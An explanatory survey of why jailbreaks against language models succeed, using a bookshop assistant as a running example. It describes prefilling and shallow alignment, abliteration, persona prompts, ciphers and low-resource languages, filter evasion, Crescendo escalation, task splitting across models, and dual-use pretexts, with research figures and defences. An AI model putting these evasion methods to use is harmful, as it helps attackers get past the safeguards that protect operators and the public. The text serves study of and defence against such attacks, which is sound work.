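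The software around the model also affects whether these attacks work. Chat models receive special markers that show which text came from the user and which from the assistant, and an invented conversation is more effective when it uses them. Ackerman and Panickssery found that removing these markers from user input, which forced the attacker to make up substitutes, stopped the attack on three of their four datasets without retraining. Anil and colleagues reduced one attack's success rate from 61 to 2 per cent by placing warnings before and after the user's text. Their basic attack also needed direct access through a programming interface, because the ChatGPT and Claude websites did not let users insert an invented history.

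### The first words of an answer

The opening words of a reply affect whether a model refuses, because the model writes one token at a time and predicts each token from the text so far, including what it has already written. A refusal will probably follow "I'm afraid", but it would be an odd way to finish a sentence that begins "The old detective leaned forward and said".

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a 2024 paper by Qi, Panda and colleagues, compared small open-weight models before and after safety training. It measured how much the training had changed the probability of each successive token in answers to harmful requests, and found most of the change in the first few tokens. Models without safety training usually went on to refuse when the opening words of their reply were fixed as a refusal, so much of what safety training achieves can come from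 the choice of opening. Safety-trained models that were given the first words of a harmful answer often completed it.

Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. It helps explain why role-play works, since a character or a story gives the model a reason to open with something other than a refusal. This link is an inference, because they fixed the opening words directly and did not study how personas change them. Giarrusso and colleagues' student red-teaming challenge gives it some support. Attacks that made the model begin with a set phrase, or planted words as if they were already part of the conversation, succeeded in 31.1 per cent of the conversations that used them, compared with 13.6 per cent across the whole challenge.

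Safety training can go deeper than this. Qi and colleagues also trained a model on replies that start to comply and then turn into a refusal, which made it much harder to get the model to keep complying after such an opening. Ackerman and Panickssery similarly trained a model to stop following a bad pattern already under way in a conversation. Operators can also block the direct version of the attack by not letting users write the start of the assistant's reply, though users can still ask for a particular opening.

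### A direction for refusal

Other researchers have looked for refusal in a model's internal activity. Each layer of a model represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of change across the numbers, much as "north-east" on a map is a fixed combination of north and east. Researchers can measure how far the activity lies along a direction, and can add to that amount or remove it.

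In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for such a pattern in 13 open-weight chat models. They averaged a model's activity over harmful requests and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Removing this direction from the model's activity largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the activity changed the behaviour. They also found that an optimised string weakened activity along this direction in one model.

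Arditi and colleagues did not show that persona prompts in general switch off the same signal. A persona could also affect how the model judges the request, before any signal to refuse arises. Later work has qualified the claim that a single direction controls refusal. In 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues reported several independent directions that affect refusal, and Piras, Mura and colleagues found that they could suppress it more effectively with several directions than with one. One direction can therefore be enough to turn refusals off even if it isn't the only thing that produces them.

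Removing the direction has become a common way to strip refusals from downloaded models, which hobbyists then call "abliterated". It is not a jailbreak in the sense used here, because it requires access to the model's internals and changes more than the prompt. The bookshop's customer could not do it, since she can only type messages.

### Detecting a jailbreak from internal activity

If jailbreak prompts leave a recognisable pattern inside a model, the operator could look for it before the model answers. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) looked for such a pattern in eight small open models, including versions of Llama and Mistral with and without training to follow instructions. They arranged the models' internal activity on jailbreak and harmless prompts in three-dimensional tables, whose dimensions were the prompts, the positions in the text and the internal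 values. They then used tensor decomposition, a standard mathematical method, to reduce each table to a few underlying patterns, which a simple classifier used to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

Kadali and Papalexakis also trained a separate classifier for each layer to find where the difference was clearest. They then had an abliterated version of Llama 3.1 8B skip the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal while it processed a prompt. This blocked 78 per cent of jailbreak attempts and left the model's behaviour intact on 94 per cent of harmless prompts. They chose an abliterated model so that its own refusals wouldn't be mistaken for the method's effect, so we can't tell from this result how much the method would add to a model that still has its safety training.

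The remaining 6 per cent would be a serious problem for a shop. If the assistant received 10,000 harmless messages a day, about 600 customers might get a worse answer or none. Kadali and Papalexakis warn that a layer can separate the two kinds of prompt well without causing the jailbreak. The classifier might partly be detecting style, since jailbreak prompts are often long and theatrical. A demanding test would compare jailbreak prompts with equally theatrical prompts from people who just want a story, since Shen and colleagues found the two to be very similar in meaning.

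This kind of detection also depends on who runs the model. A developer can read the internal activity of its own models, and anyone can do the same with an open-weight model. A bookshop that rents a model through an API usually sees only the text, so it would have to rely on its supplier for detection.

### Are persona prompts obsolete?

Some evidence suggests that persona jailbreaks may have been mainly a problem of ChatGPT's first year. The original DAN family of prompts stopped spreading after October 2023, most of the famous prompts failed on the next version of GPT-3.5, and Claude v1.3 had resisted nearly all of them months earlier.

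Role-play still got past refusals in measurements from 2025 and 2026. In the 2025 student challenge, role-play and fiction appeared in 696 conversations, about half of the total, and succeeded in 105 of them (15.1 per cent), more than twice the rate for students who simply asked. DAN prompts, by then more than two years old, still worked about a third of the time. Giarrusso and colleagues also found that a milder tactic, presenting a request as research or an experiment, was the only technique that succeeded at least once on all nine tasks. Role-play also ranked near the top in MLCommons' 2026 benchmark.

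These results come from open-weight models, and the students attacked a small one. They show that the technique still works on models businesses can download today, but they don't show how often it works on the strongest commercial models with filters around them. A frontier developer has probably trained its models on every well-known persona prompt, so pasting in an old one is likely to fail.

A persona may also work better combined with other techniques than alone. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model can resist individually may succeed together, because the combination takes the request further from what safety training covered. Anil and colleagues had similarly found that many-shot prompting needed fewer examples when combined with an instruction based on competing objectives.

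### Training models to reason about their rules

Since late 2024, developers have had another way to deal with the conflict. They can train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, to consider the safety rules in that working. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar et al., 2024) describes one method, developed by OpenAI for its o-series models. The developer gives a model the relevant rules and has it write worked answers that refer to them. Another model selects the best answers, and the developer trains on these with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model learns to recall the rules by itself. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that comply with the rules.

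This means the bookshop assistant no longer has to decide whether to refuse in the first few words of its reply. Before it starts the detective's scene, it can work out that the story would reveal the thief, that the shop's rule covers endings however the customer asks for them, and that it could write the scene up to the moment before the revelation. The same reasoning can also prevent refusals of harmless requests. A customer who wants help with her own detective story is not asking for the ending of a book in the shop, so the assistant can let her detective name anyone she likes. In its own tests of its products, OpenAI reported better resistance to jailbreaks and fewer refusals of harmless requests than with its earlier GPT-4o model.

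Reasoning does not remove the competing objectives, because the model still has to decide whether a story is innocent, and it does so in text that the user's prompt can influence. In 2025, Kuo and colleagues showed in *H-CoT* that attackers could exploit this with a kind of role-play in which the attacker writes the model's own part. They added passages to their requests that imitated a reasoning model's working, as if it had already checked the rules and moved on to the task. Several commercial reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, then refused far less often.

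## Why do encodings and unfamiliar languages get through?

Pre-training teaches language models to understand many kinds of text, including code, ciphers and a great many languages. Safety training uses a much smaller set of examples, mostly in ordinary English, so a model can understand a harmful request in an unfamiliar form without having learned to refuse it. Wei and colleagues call this weakness mismatched generalisation.

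Suppose the bookshop customer uses ROT13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, to ask who took the diamond. Internet users have long hidden spoilers this way, so the underlying model has probably seen many examples. But when the shop fine-tuned the model to keep endings secret, it used only sample customer messages in plain English. The assistant may therefore understand the question without having learned to decline it.

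### What each disguise relies on

- **Character encodings** represent text in a different set of symbols, following a public standard. Software uses one of them, Base64, to send files as plain characters. Examples are common online, so a large model can learn to read it directly.
- **Substitution ciphers** replace each letter with another. In ROT13, "diamond" becomes "qvnzbaq". The model has to know the rule already or be able to apply one that the user explains.
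- **Altered spelling** swaps letters for similar-looking symbols, drops vowels or inserts characters that don't show on screen. Models have processed so many typing errors that they can often recover the word, while a filter that looks for particular words may miss it.
- **Code and structured data** put the request inside a program or a form with labelled fields. Models have had a lot of practice at completing both, and few of those examples end in a refusal.
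- **Rarely used languages** involve no trick at all. The model has learned enough of the language to answer, but its developer has few examples of refusals in it.
- **Text inside images** relies on the ability of newer models to read writing in a picture. The question can be in plain English, but a filter that receives only typed text never gets it.

Researchers have published many variations on these methods, most of which exploit the same mismatch.

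In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested Base64 on the same 32 harmful requests they used for persona prompts. When both the request and the answer had to be in Base64, GPT-4 answered 11 of the 32 and Claude v1.3 answered 12. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 answered 3 and Claude v1.3 answered none. The researchers infer that a readable opening to the reply helps cause a refusal. This fits other evidence that a reply's first words matter.

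A disguised request also fails if the model can't understand it. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 5 of the 32 requests in ROT13, but 20 of its replies were unclear, usually a sign that it had not understood. It answered only 3 when the researchers swapped letters for symbols. The encodings worked better when combined with other techniques. When the researchers added instructions that exploit competing objectives to the Base64 attack, GPT-4 answered 18 requests and Claude v1.3 answered 21.

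### Translating harmful requests in 2023

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) is the best-known study of translation as a way to disguise harmful requests. A low-resource language is one with little text available for training, however many people speak it. The researchers took 520 harmful instructions from the public AdvBench test collection and used Google Translate to put each into 12 languages, four each with low, medium and high resources. They gave the translations to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, translated its replies back into English, and labelled each reply by hand as an answer, a refusal or unclear.

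GPT-4 answered fewer than 1 per cent of the requests in English, but 53 per cent in Zulu and 43 per cent in Scots Gaelic. It answered 79 per cent in at least one of the four low-resource languages. This is the study's headline figure, and it describes an attacker who tries all four. A single attempt in one of these languages succeeded about 35 per cent of the time on average. GPT-4 answered 22 per cent of the requests in at least one of the medium-resource languages, and 11 per cent in at least one of the high-resource ones.

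The danger seems greatest where a model knows a language well enough to answer but has had little safety training in it. In Hmong and Guarani, which were among the languages GPT-4 knew least, about two-thirds of its replies were unclear, and it often just identified the language or translated the request. Answers to translated requests were less detailed than those from a persona prompt in English, but Yong and colleagues counted any on-topic harmful reply as a success. They had no access to GPT-4's training data, so they could show that translation worked but not why.

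### Multilingual safety since 2025

Small open-weight models still refuse far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9 per cent in medium-resource ones and 43.9 per cent in low-resource ones. The drop from high- to low-resource languages was much smaller for Google's Gemma 2 (from 94.5 to 70.3 per cent) than for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (from 85.6 to 28.8 per cent), so even a model of this size can refuse most harmful requests in low-resource languages.

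Government AI institutes from Singapore, Japan, the UK and elsewhere found a smaller gap in two larger open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that overall safety in nine other languages was within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks and prompt injections was the weakest area. At least one of the models gave acceptable replies only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. Japanese has plenty of training text, so a shortage of data can't fully explain this. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

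Results for commercial models are mixed. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a safety score of 77.5 per cent across 18 languages, compared with 67 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 51.75 per cent for ByteDance's Doubao 1.8. All 18 languages are widely used online, so these scores are weak evidence about Zulu or Guarani. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested a less common language, Hausa, on GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. In 1,440 trials, safety depended on the combination of language and the period in which the request was set, and the models were not simply less safe in Hausa than in English. *Section 8*, a third party's summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes minimal differences across seven languages.

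Some of the measured gap may come from the graders. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared two automatic evaluators on replies in ten African languages. The baseline evaluator recorded few refusals of unsafe prompts in most of these languages, with Amharic and Swahili among the exceptions. The researchers' own evaluator recorded more, perhaps partly because it could process longer texts without cutting them off. In the government institutes' test, the automated judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese replies. Across languages, the judge's most common error was accepting replies that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content.

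A model can also be both too permissive and too restrictive in the same language. *IndicSafe* (2026) found fewer safe answers in Odia, Gujarati and Kannada than in Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. Models also refused more often and gave more ambiguous replies in Odia and Kannada. A bookshop customer who writes in Odia might therefore find it easier to get a forbidden ending and harder to get an ordinary recommendation.

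### Harm that the model detects but does not refuse

Mismatched generalisation could mean that the model doesn't detect the harm in an unfamiliar language, or that it detects the harm but doesn't refuse. To find out which, Aziz and colleagues looked inside their three models. They used Arditi and colleagues' method to derive a direction from requests in ten high-resource languages, then scored the harmfulness of each request in other languages by how far it lay along that direction.

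The scores still separated harmful from harmless requests. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 85 per cent of the time, even where the model seldom refused. But harmful requests in low-resource languages tended to score lower, so fewer reached the level at which the model usually refuses. When the researchers increased the activity along this direction, the models refused many more of these requests, though not all.

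In these models, safety training partly extended to low-resource languages, but the signal was often too weak to cause a refusal. We don't know whether the same is true of much larger models or of ciphers.

### When the model can read what the filter cannot

Most services also have filters, which may handle these languages and encodings less well than the model does. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) warns that attackers can evade a filter by writing a request in another alphabet that the model can still read. The Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says it is unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from models, filters or both. It recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately, because a developer who tests only the whole service won't know which part to repair.

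Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two small open-weight filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of 19 encodings in *Unread or Unenforced?*. Neither filter blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful prompts in any of the true ciphers. WildGuard blocked 45 of the harmless prompts in plain English, so leniency alone doesn't explain its misses. When the harmful prompts used full-width letters, the wide characters found in some East Asian text, Llama Guard blocked 85 but WildGuard blocked none.

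A filter can miss an encoded prompt because it fails to recover the meaning, or because it recovers the meaning but still classifies the prompt as safe. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise harmful content from the filter's internal activity on plain text, then applied it to the encoded prompts. When the text contained invisible characters, about 8 of the 100 harmful prompts got past Llama Guard even though the classifier detected harmful content in the filter's internal activity. The figure for WildGuard was about 7. More safety training could correct these mistakes, but it won't help a filter that can't recover the meaning.

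The researchers could not tell which kind of failure had occurred with the ciphers. Their first analysis suggested that Llama Guard had understood 77 of 100 harmful prompts in one simple cipher and blocked none of them. But the model Llama Guard was built from could not decode that cipher at all, so Llama Guard had probably picked up superficial features of the text.

Putting a request in an image can hide it from a text-only filter. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested this with plainly worded requests, and the filter gave the same verdict on all 300 inputs, from the obviously harmful to the innocuous. Without any filter, the model still refused most of the harmful requests, and attacks succeeded only 3 to 6 per cent of the time. A request that the filter can't check may therefore still fail, but the model is the only protection at that point.

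### A question in cipher at the bookshop

When the customer sends her question in ROT13, the bookshop's input filter lets it through. The filter is a small model that never learned the cipher, so it finds nothing about diamonds or endings in the message. It could have caught the question if the shop had decoded the message first or set the filter to block anything unreadable.

The language model can decode the question and may still refuse. It is more likely to refuse if it first writes the question out in plain English, because the decoded version resembles the requests it has learned to decline. If it doesn't refuse, its answer names the thief.

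The output filter has a good chance of catching an answer in plain English, but an answer in ROT13 poses the same problem for it as the coded message did for the input filter. Even a readable reply could hide the ending. If the customer's coded message included a numbered list of the house guests, the assistant could reply with only a number, and nobody could tell from the reply alone that it identifies the thief.

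Monitoring could catch the exchange later if the shop ran stored conversations through a more capable model or noticed that one customer kept writing in cipher.

### How greater capability changes the gap

A weaker model can be safer because it doesn't understand the disguise. In 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a harmful answer to only 1 of 32 requests in Base64 because 29 of its replies were unclear, while GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 11. The researchers predicted that larger models would learn to follow instructions in more forms, giving developers more to protect. Models can also help find new disguises. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to devise one, it suggested altered spelling in Spanish.

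This affects filters too. If the bookshop replaces its language model with a more capable one but keeps the old filters, the new model may understand ciphers that the old one could not. That would give the shop a new weakness even though its filters work as well as before.

Greater capability can also help with defence, because a model that decodes a request may recognise what the user wants. A reasoning model can decode the message in its working and check the result against its rules before answering. There is some evidence that a model can learn to refuse requests in a form it understands. Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered only 1 of 520 Base64 requests, a few months after Wei and colleagues had got answers to 11 of 32. But the two studies used different requests, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 against Base64 attacks specifically, in which case the improvement may not extend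 to other encodings.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that jailbreaks that hide the meaning of a request or reply also tend to reduce the model's capabilities, though by widely varying amounts. The researchers expect attackers to find methods that preserve more of the model's ability, so developers can't rely on this loss as a safeguard.

### Defences and their costs

Operators can decode or translate a message before they filter it. Zhang and colleagues cite DecipherGuard, a 2025 system that used this approach to repair much of filters' weakness against encoded prompts. But a decoder only helps with schemes it can recognise, and a customer can invent a cipher and explain it to the assistant. The extra step also takes time and computing power, even though nearly all customers write plainly. Translation is least reliable in languages with little training text, where safety training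 is also often weakest.

A filter on the output doesn't have to recognise every disguise in the input. But the model has to write at least part of an answer before the filter can judge it, so the customer either waits or sees a reply that may stop halfway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* points out that a filter can interpret many encoded replies, including those in Base64, without seeing the question. To judge replies whose meaning depends on the question, the filter needs both, so it has to process more text in every exchange.

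Wei and colleagues argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter as capable as the model would be much more likely to understand whatever the model can. But running a second model of the same size on every message might roughly double the bookshop's computing costs, and the second model could share the first one's blind spots.

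Zhang and colleagues describe a 2026 theoretical result by Fairoze and colleagues, who showed that no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can separate all adversarial prompts from harmless ones. Fairoze and colleagues also built prompts that got past four commercial systems and 14 open-weight filters. A fast filter can still stop most ordinary attempts, even if it misses specially designed prompts.

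Another option is to detect harmful requests from the model's internal activity. Aziz and colleagues built such a detector and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. When the detector flagged a request as harmful, their method strengthened the model's tendency to refuse, and otherwise weakened it. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose to 54.5 percentage points, compared with 33.6 for the better of two existing methods. The method needs examples in every language and access to the model's internals, and a bookshop that rents its model through an API usually doesn't have that access.

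The simplest defence is to refuse unreadable input. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes detecting it by measuring the average number of characters per token. The tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, usually keeps common words in one or two pieces but breaks unfamiliar strings into many. "Diamond" might be a single token, while "qvnzbaq" would need several. The researchers report that this method separates encoded from ordinary text almost perfectly and takes very little computation. It also works on short strings, so it can find an encoded passage in a longer message.

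This defence blocks harmless encoded text along with harmful requests. A bookshop could probably accept that, but a coding assistant's users often have good reasons to paste in encoded data. Operators also need to be careful with languages that a tokeniser handles badly, because a threshold set for English could block people for writing in their own language. Yong and colleagues estimate that about 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages.

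## Why does a request succeed when it is split, disguised or approached gradually?

Safety training and filters work best on a request that states its harmful aim openly in one place. An attacker can instead work towards the aim over several messages, split the request into parts that look harmless, or present it as a legitimate task. All three methods can use plain English, without role-play or encoding.

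### Gradual escalation

Suppose the customer first asks the bookshop's assistant what happens at the birthday dinner in *The Moonstone*. She then asks who stayed in the house that night and what each told the detective, and the assistant writes a paragraph on every guest. Next she asks which account was incomplete, and then what that guest left out. By now the assistant has written a page about the investigation, and the natural next paragraph gives away the ending, although her last message mentions neither the diamond nor the thief.

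In Crescendo, a method named by researchers at Microsoft, the attacker opens with a general question and then keeps asking for a little more of something in the model's latest reply. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) compares this to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone who has agreed to a small favour becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. An input filter detects little because the most incriminating words in the conversation are in the model's replies.

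The researchers tested the effect of each step by trying to get Meta's Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They first asked about the history of swearing, then about the history of one swear word, and finally for a paragraph using "it". They estimated the chance of compliance from the probability that the reply would open with "Sure" rather than "I", as in "I cannot". The chance was 99.9 per cent after all three messages, but 17.3 per cent without the first. When they named the word in the third message instead of saying "it", the chance fell below 1 per cent. In this conversation, the attack needed both the earlier context and the indirect reference.

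Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for an explanation in the internal activity of a small Llama 3 model. They took five successful Crescendo conversations, kept the final harmful answer fixed, and varied how many of the preceding exchanges the model received with it. As they added more of the conversation, a classifier trained on the model's internal activity labeled less of the same answer as harmful. The sharpest drop usually came with the first extra exchange. They tentatively suggest that no single message contains enough harmful context to trigger a refusal, so the model continues to treat the exchange as harmless.

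This could also explain why a defence against single messages may fail in a conversation. One such defence, called circuit breakers, trains a model so that its internal activity is diverted when it starts to produce harmful content. A range of single-message attacks succeeded against it 3.8 per cent of the time on average, while automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time. The gap is approximate because the two figures come from different tests and the automated judge's ratings of success did not always match the researchers'.

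### More turns or more tries?

A longer conversation also gives an attacker more chances. Russinovich and colleagues built a tool that used GPT-4 to write the attacker's messages, and tested it on 50 harmful tasks. The tool made ten runs at each task, of up to ten rounds each, and could delete a refused question and try another. At least one run succeeded on 49 of the 50 tasks against GPT-4 and on all 50 against Google's Gemini Pro. The average success rate per run was 56.2 per cent for GPT-4 and 82.6 per cent for Gemini Pro. These per-run figures are a better measure of the method, because ten independent runs at 56 per cent would almost guarantee a success. The next best method they tried on GPT-4 averaged 40 per cent.

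Later studies disagree about how much more often attacks succeed over several turns than in one. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found average success rates of 21.0 per cent in one turn and 24.1 per cent over several, but these averages combined opposite results for individual models. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7 per cent worked only over several turns and 8.3 per cent only in one, while every attack that worked on GPT-3.5 over several turns also worked in one. *AutoAdv* (2025) reported a much larger difference, from 35 per cent in one turn to 86 per cent over five. Its attacker revised each message based on the model's last reply, so the difference combines the effect of the conversation with that of the extra attempts.

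In *MultiBreak* (2026), which compared the two formats on the same harmful aims, success also rose with the length of the conversation. In *SafeDialBench* (2025), safety scores held steady for three or four turns and then fell sharply, so a tester who stopped after three messages could miss the drop.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, tried to separate the strength of a method from the effort behind it. They ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests with the same limits on turns and retries and the same judges. The ranking of the attacks changed substantially, and some lost much of their advantage. Most of the remaining variation came from how an attack wrote its next message. An attack that combined parts of Crescendo with parts of another beat both on 19 of 21 models. Real attackers can be persistent too, so the high success rates in earlier studies are real,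 but they mean little unless the study also reports how many turns and retries it allowed.

Escalation still requires the model to write the forbidden answer, which an output filter can detect. When Russinovich and colleagues tried ten tasks by hand on Google's Gemini service, Gemini Pro complied with all ten, but two triggered an output filter.

### Splitting the task

A customer can get the forbidden answer without asking for it by splitting the task across three conversations. She asks the assistant which of the guests had debts, then who went to London soon after the birthday, then who had dealings with a moneylender. Any bookseller might give her each of these lists, but the only name on all three is the answer she wanted.

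Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) argue in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that when a request is split into separate questions, the harm lies in the combined answers, so a safeguard can judge every answer correctly and still fail to protect the information. They distinguish this from splitting up a request's wording for the model to reassemble, where the model still produces a forbidden reply, and from jailbreaking, where a refusal has to fail. But splitting a request into separate questions still counts as a jailbreak if the term covers any prompting that obtains what the safeguards were meant to block.

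To measure the effect, Glukhov and colleagues had a small model attack a larger one protected by the Llama Guard 3 filter. The small model broke a question about dangerous biology or chemistry into simpler ones, put these to the larger model, and used the replies to choose among several possible answers. The researchers then compared the probability it gave to the correct answer before and after the attack:

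leakage = *p*<sub>after</sub> × log(*p*<sub>after</sub> / *p*<sub>before</sub>)

The first factor gives more weight to cases where the attacker ends up confident. If the customer's belief in the right suspect rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the leakage is about 1.98, using natural logarithms. If it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent, the ratio is the same but the leakage is only about 0.02, because she still has little idea who did it.

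With Mistral 7B as the attacker, splitting leaked an average of 0.95 on the biology questions. PAIR, an established method in which one model repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak prompt for another, leaked 0.43. For scale, going from a blind guess among four answers to certainty would score about 1.39. Splitting also triggered the filter less often, about 0.34 times per attack compared with 1.15 for PAIR. It leaked more than PAIR in all four combinations of attacker and subject, though in one of them the difference could easily have been due to chance.

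A similar problem affects secrets that an operator puts in a model's prompt. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's harmless replies carry some information about such a secret even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it. In the paper, an attacker trained to exploit this recovered full US Social Security numbers from agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

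Glukhov and colleagues proved that any defence which guarantees a limit on what each answer reveals also makes the model less useful to honest people who want related information. Their example is a defence that sometimes returns a blank reply. Suppose the bookshop will tolerate a total leakage of 1 over 20 questions, or 0.05 for each, and the most revealing question could leak 0.5. The assistant could then answer only one time in ten, and a student who wanted to discuss the guests' debts would get a blank reply the other nine times.

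### Using a second model

The customer could also have another model put the pieces together. She could ask the shop's assistant for a detailed account of the evidence without the solution, then give that account to a free model on her laptop. That model may be too small to have memorized the plot, but it has no rule against naming the thief.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested splitting a harmful task between two models. A capable model does the difficult but harmless part, and a weaker model with fewer restrictions does the easy but harmful part. One task was to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus wrote a sound program, and Llama 2 70B then edited it to add the flaw. The pair succeeded on 43 per cent of 300 examples, while neither model managed more than about 3 per cent alone. The gain was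 smaller with Mistral 7B, which succeeded on 24 per cent alone and 50 per cent with help from Opus. GPT-4 judged the results, so these figures depend on its ability to recognise a working program with the right flaw.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared splitting with other attacks on newer models. It used 50 harmful biology questions that weak models usually got wrong and that a safety-trained model refused. The table shows, for three of the models tested, the percentage of these questions that an attacker answered correctly with the model's help.

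| Model attacked | Asked directly | Crescendo | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 13.0 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 20.7 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 86.0 | 82.0 |

Splitting helped most against models that refused the direct question. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often, so the attacker needed splitting less. Splitting wasn't always the best method even against a cautious model, since one single-message attack did equally well on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions were multiple choice, so an attacker could get some right by guessing.

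### Does the attacker have to know the answer already?

One objection is that only an expert could split a dangerous task sensibly, and an expert needs the model less. For example, the customer has to realise that debts and moneylenders matter before she can ask about them.

The experiments suggest that splitting a question takes less knowledge than answering it. Brown and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to split the questions, a small open-weight model that did little better than guessing at answering them itself. They improved its splitting by training it on 700 examples from harmless subjects, which did not teach it the missing biology. On questions that the strong model would answer directly, splitting gave worse results than asking. This suggests that the attack works by avoiding refusals, not by helping the models reason.

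Jones and colleagues also automated the process. A weak model, Mixtral 8x7B, proposed three harmless programming tasks related to a hacking task. Claude 3 Opus solved them, and Mixtral used the solutions as examples. Mixtral's success rate on the hacking tasks rose from 11 to 22 per cent.

The objection is stronger outside these tests. A multiple-choice question gives the attacker the possible answers, whereas someone with an open-ended project has to decide what to ask, notice when a reply is wrong and do the practical work. The customer with three lists of guests can check them against each other, but if one list is wrong she may accuse an innocent man. Splitting therefore reduces the knowledge an attacker needs but does not eliminate it.

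### The same words from a defender and an attacker

In the third form of indirection, the customer asks for the ending but gives a respectable reason. She says she teaches English and is preparing a lesson on how Collins hides his clues, so she needs to know which ones point to the thief. This might be a lie, but a real teacher could send the same message.

Security researchers call knowledge or tools dual-use when they serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A programmer who asks a model to find the flaws in some code may want to repair them or use them to break in. Anthropic's dispute with the US government over Fable 5 centered on a request of this kind. If a defender and an attacker would write the same words, a more capable filter is no better at determining from those words which of them sent the request.

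This ambiguity makes disguise effective. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested 100 harmful behaviours on ten models. Mixing a harmful request with harmless academic material succeeded on the first message 72 per cent of the time, and presenting it as AI safety research succeeded 68 per cent of the time. These were the most effective openings tested, so a typical disguise would probably succeed less often.

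The operator can look for evidence outside the text. The bookshop could check whether the customer has a school account, or when she bought the novel. If she bought it two months ago, she has probably finished it. A software company could check that a user controls the code she wants examined. Even so, a genuine teacher could tell her class the ending.

An operator that can't tell who sent a message has to choose one answer for everyone who sends it. If both teachers and cheats send the same message, a refusal turns away the teachers and an answer helps the cheats. The better choice depends on how many of each there are and how much harm the answer could do. That is why a shop might take a teacher's word about a novel when a laboratory would not take a stranger's word about a pathogen. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about capabilities in general. A model that is only good at explaining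 server logs could help an attacker prepare material for a weaker model, but it could also help a company spot the attack.

### Monitoring across conversations and accounts

A safeguard can detect a pattern only if it has access to enough of it. A filter that reads one message at a time will miss the gradual approach to the ending, while one that reads the whole conversation may catch it. If the customer asks about debts on Monday and moneylenders on Thursday, the shop has to connect two conversations. If eight members of a book club each ask one question from their own accounts and then share the answers, the shop has to connect eight customers, who may be doing nothing wrong.

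This kind of misuse occurs outside the laboratory. Brown and colleagues cite a 2025 report about people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities, asking for help with cover letters and interview questions as any jobseeker might. Brown and colleagues consider the pattern typical of misuse that AI companies have reported, including the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025.

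In the same study, the filter Llama Guard 3 had to distinguish pieces of harmful questions from pieces of acceptable ones in the same field. Given one of each, it ranked the harmful piece as more suspicious 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For ordinary jailbreak prompts, the figure was 71 per cent. Training the filter on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 76 and 89 per cent respectively.

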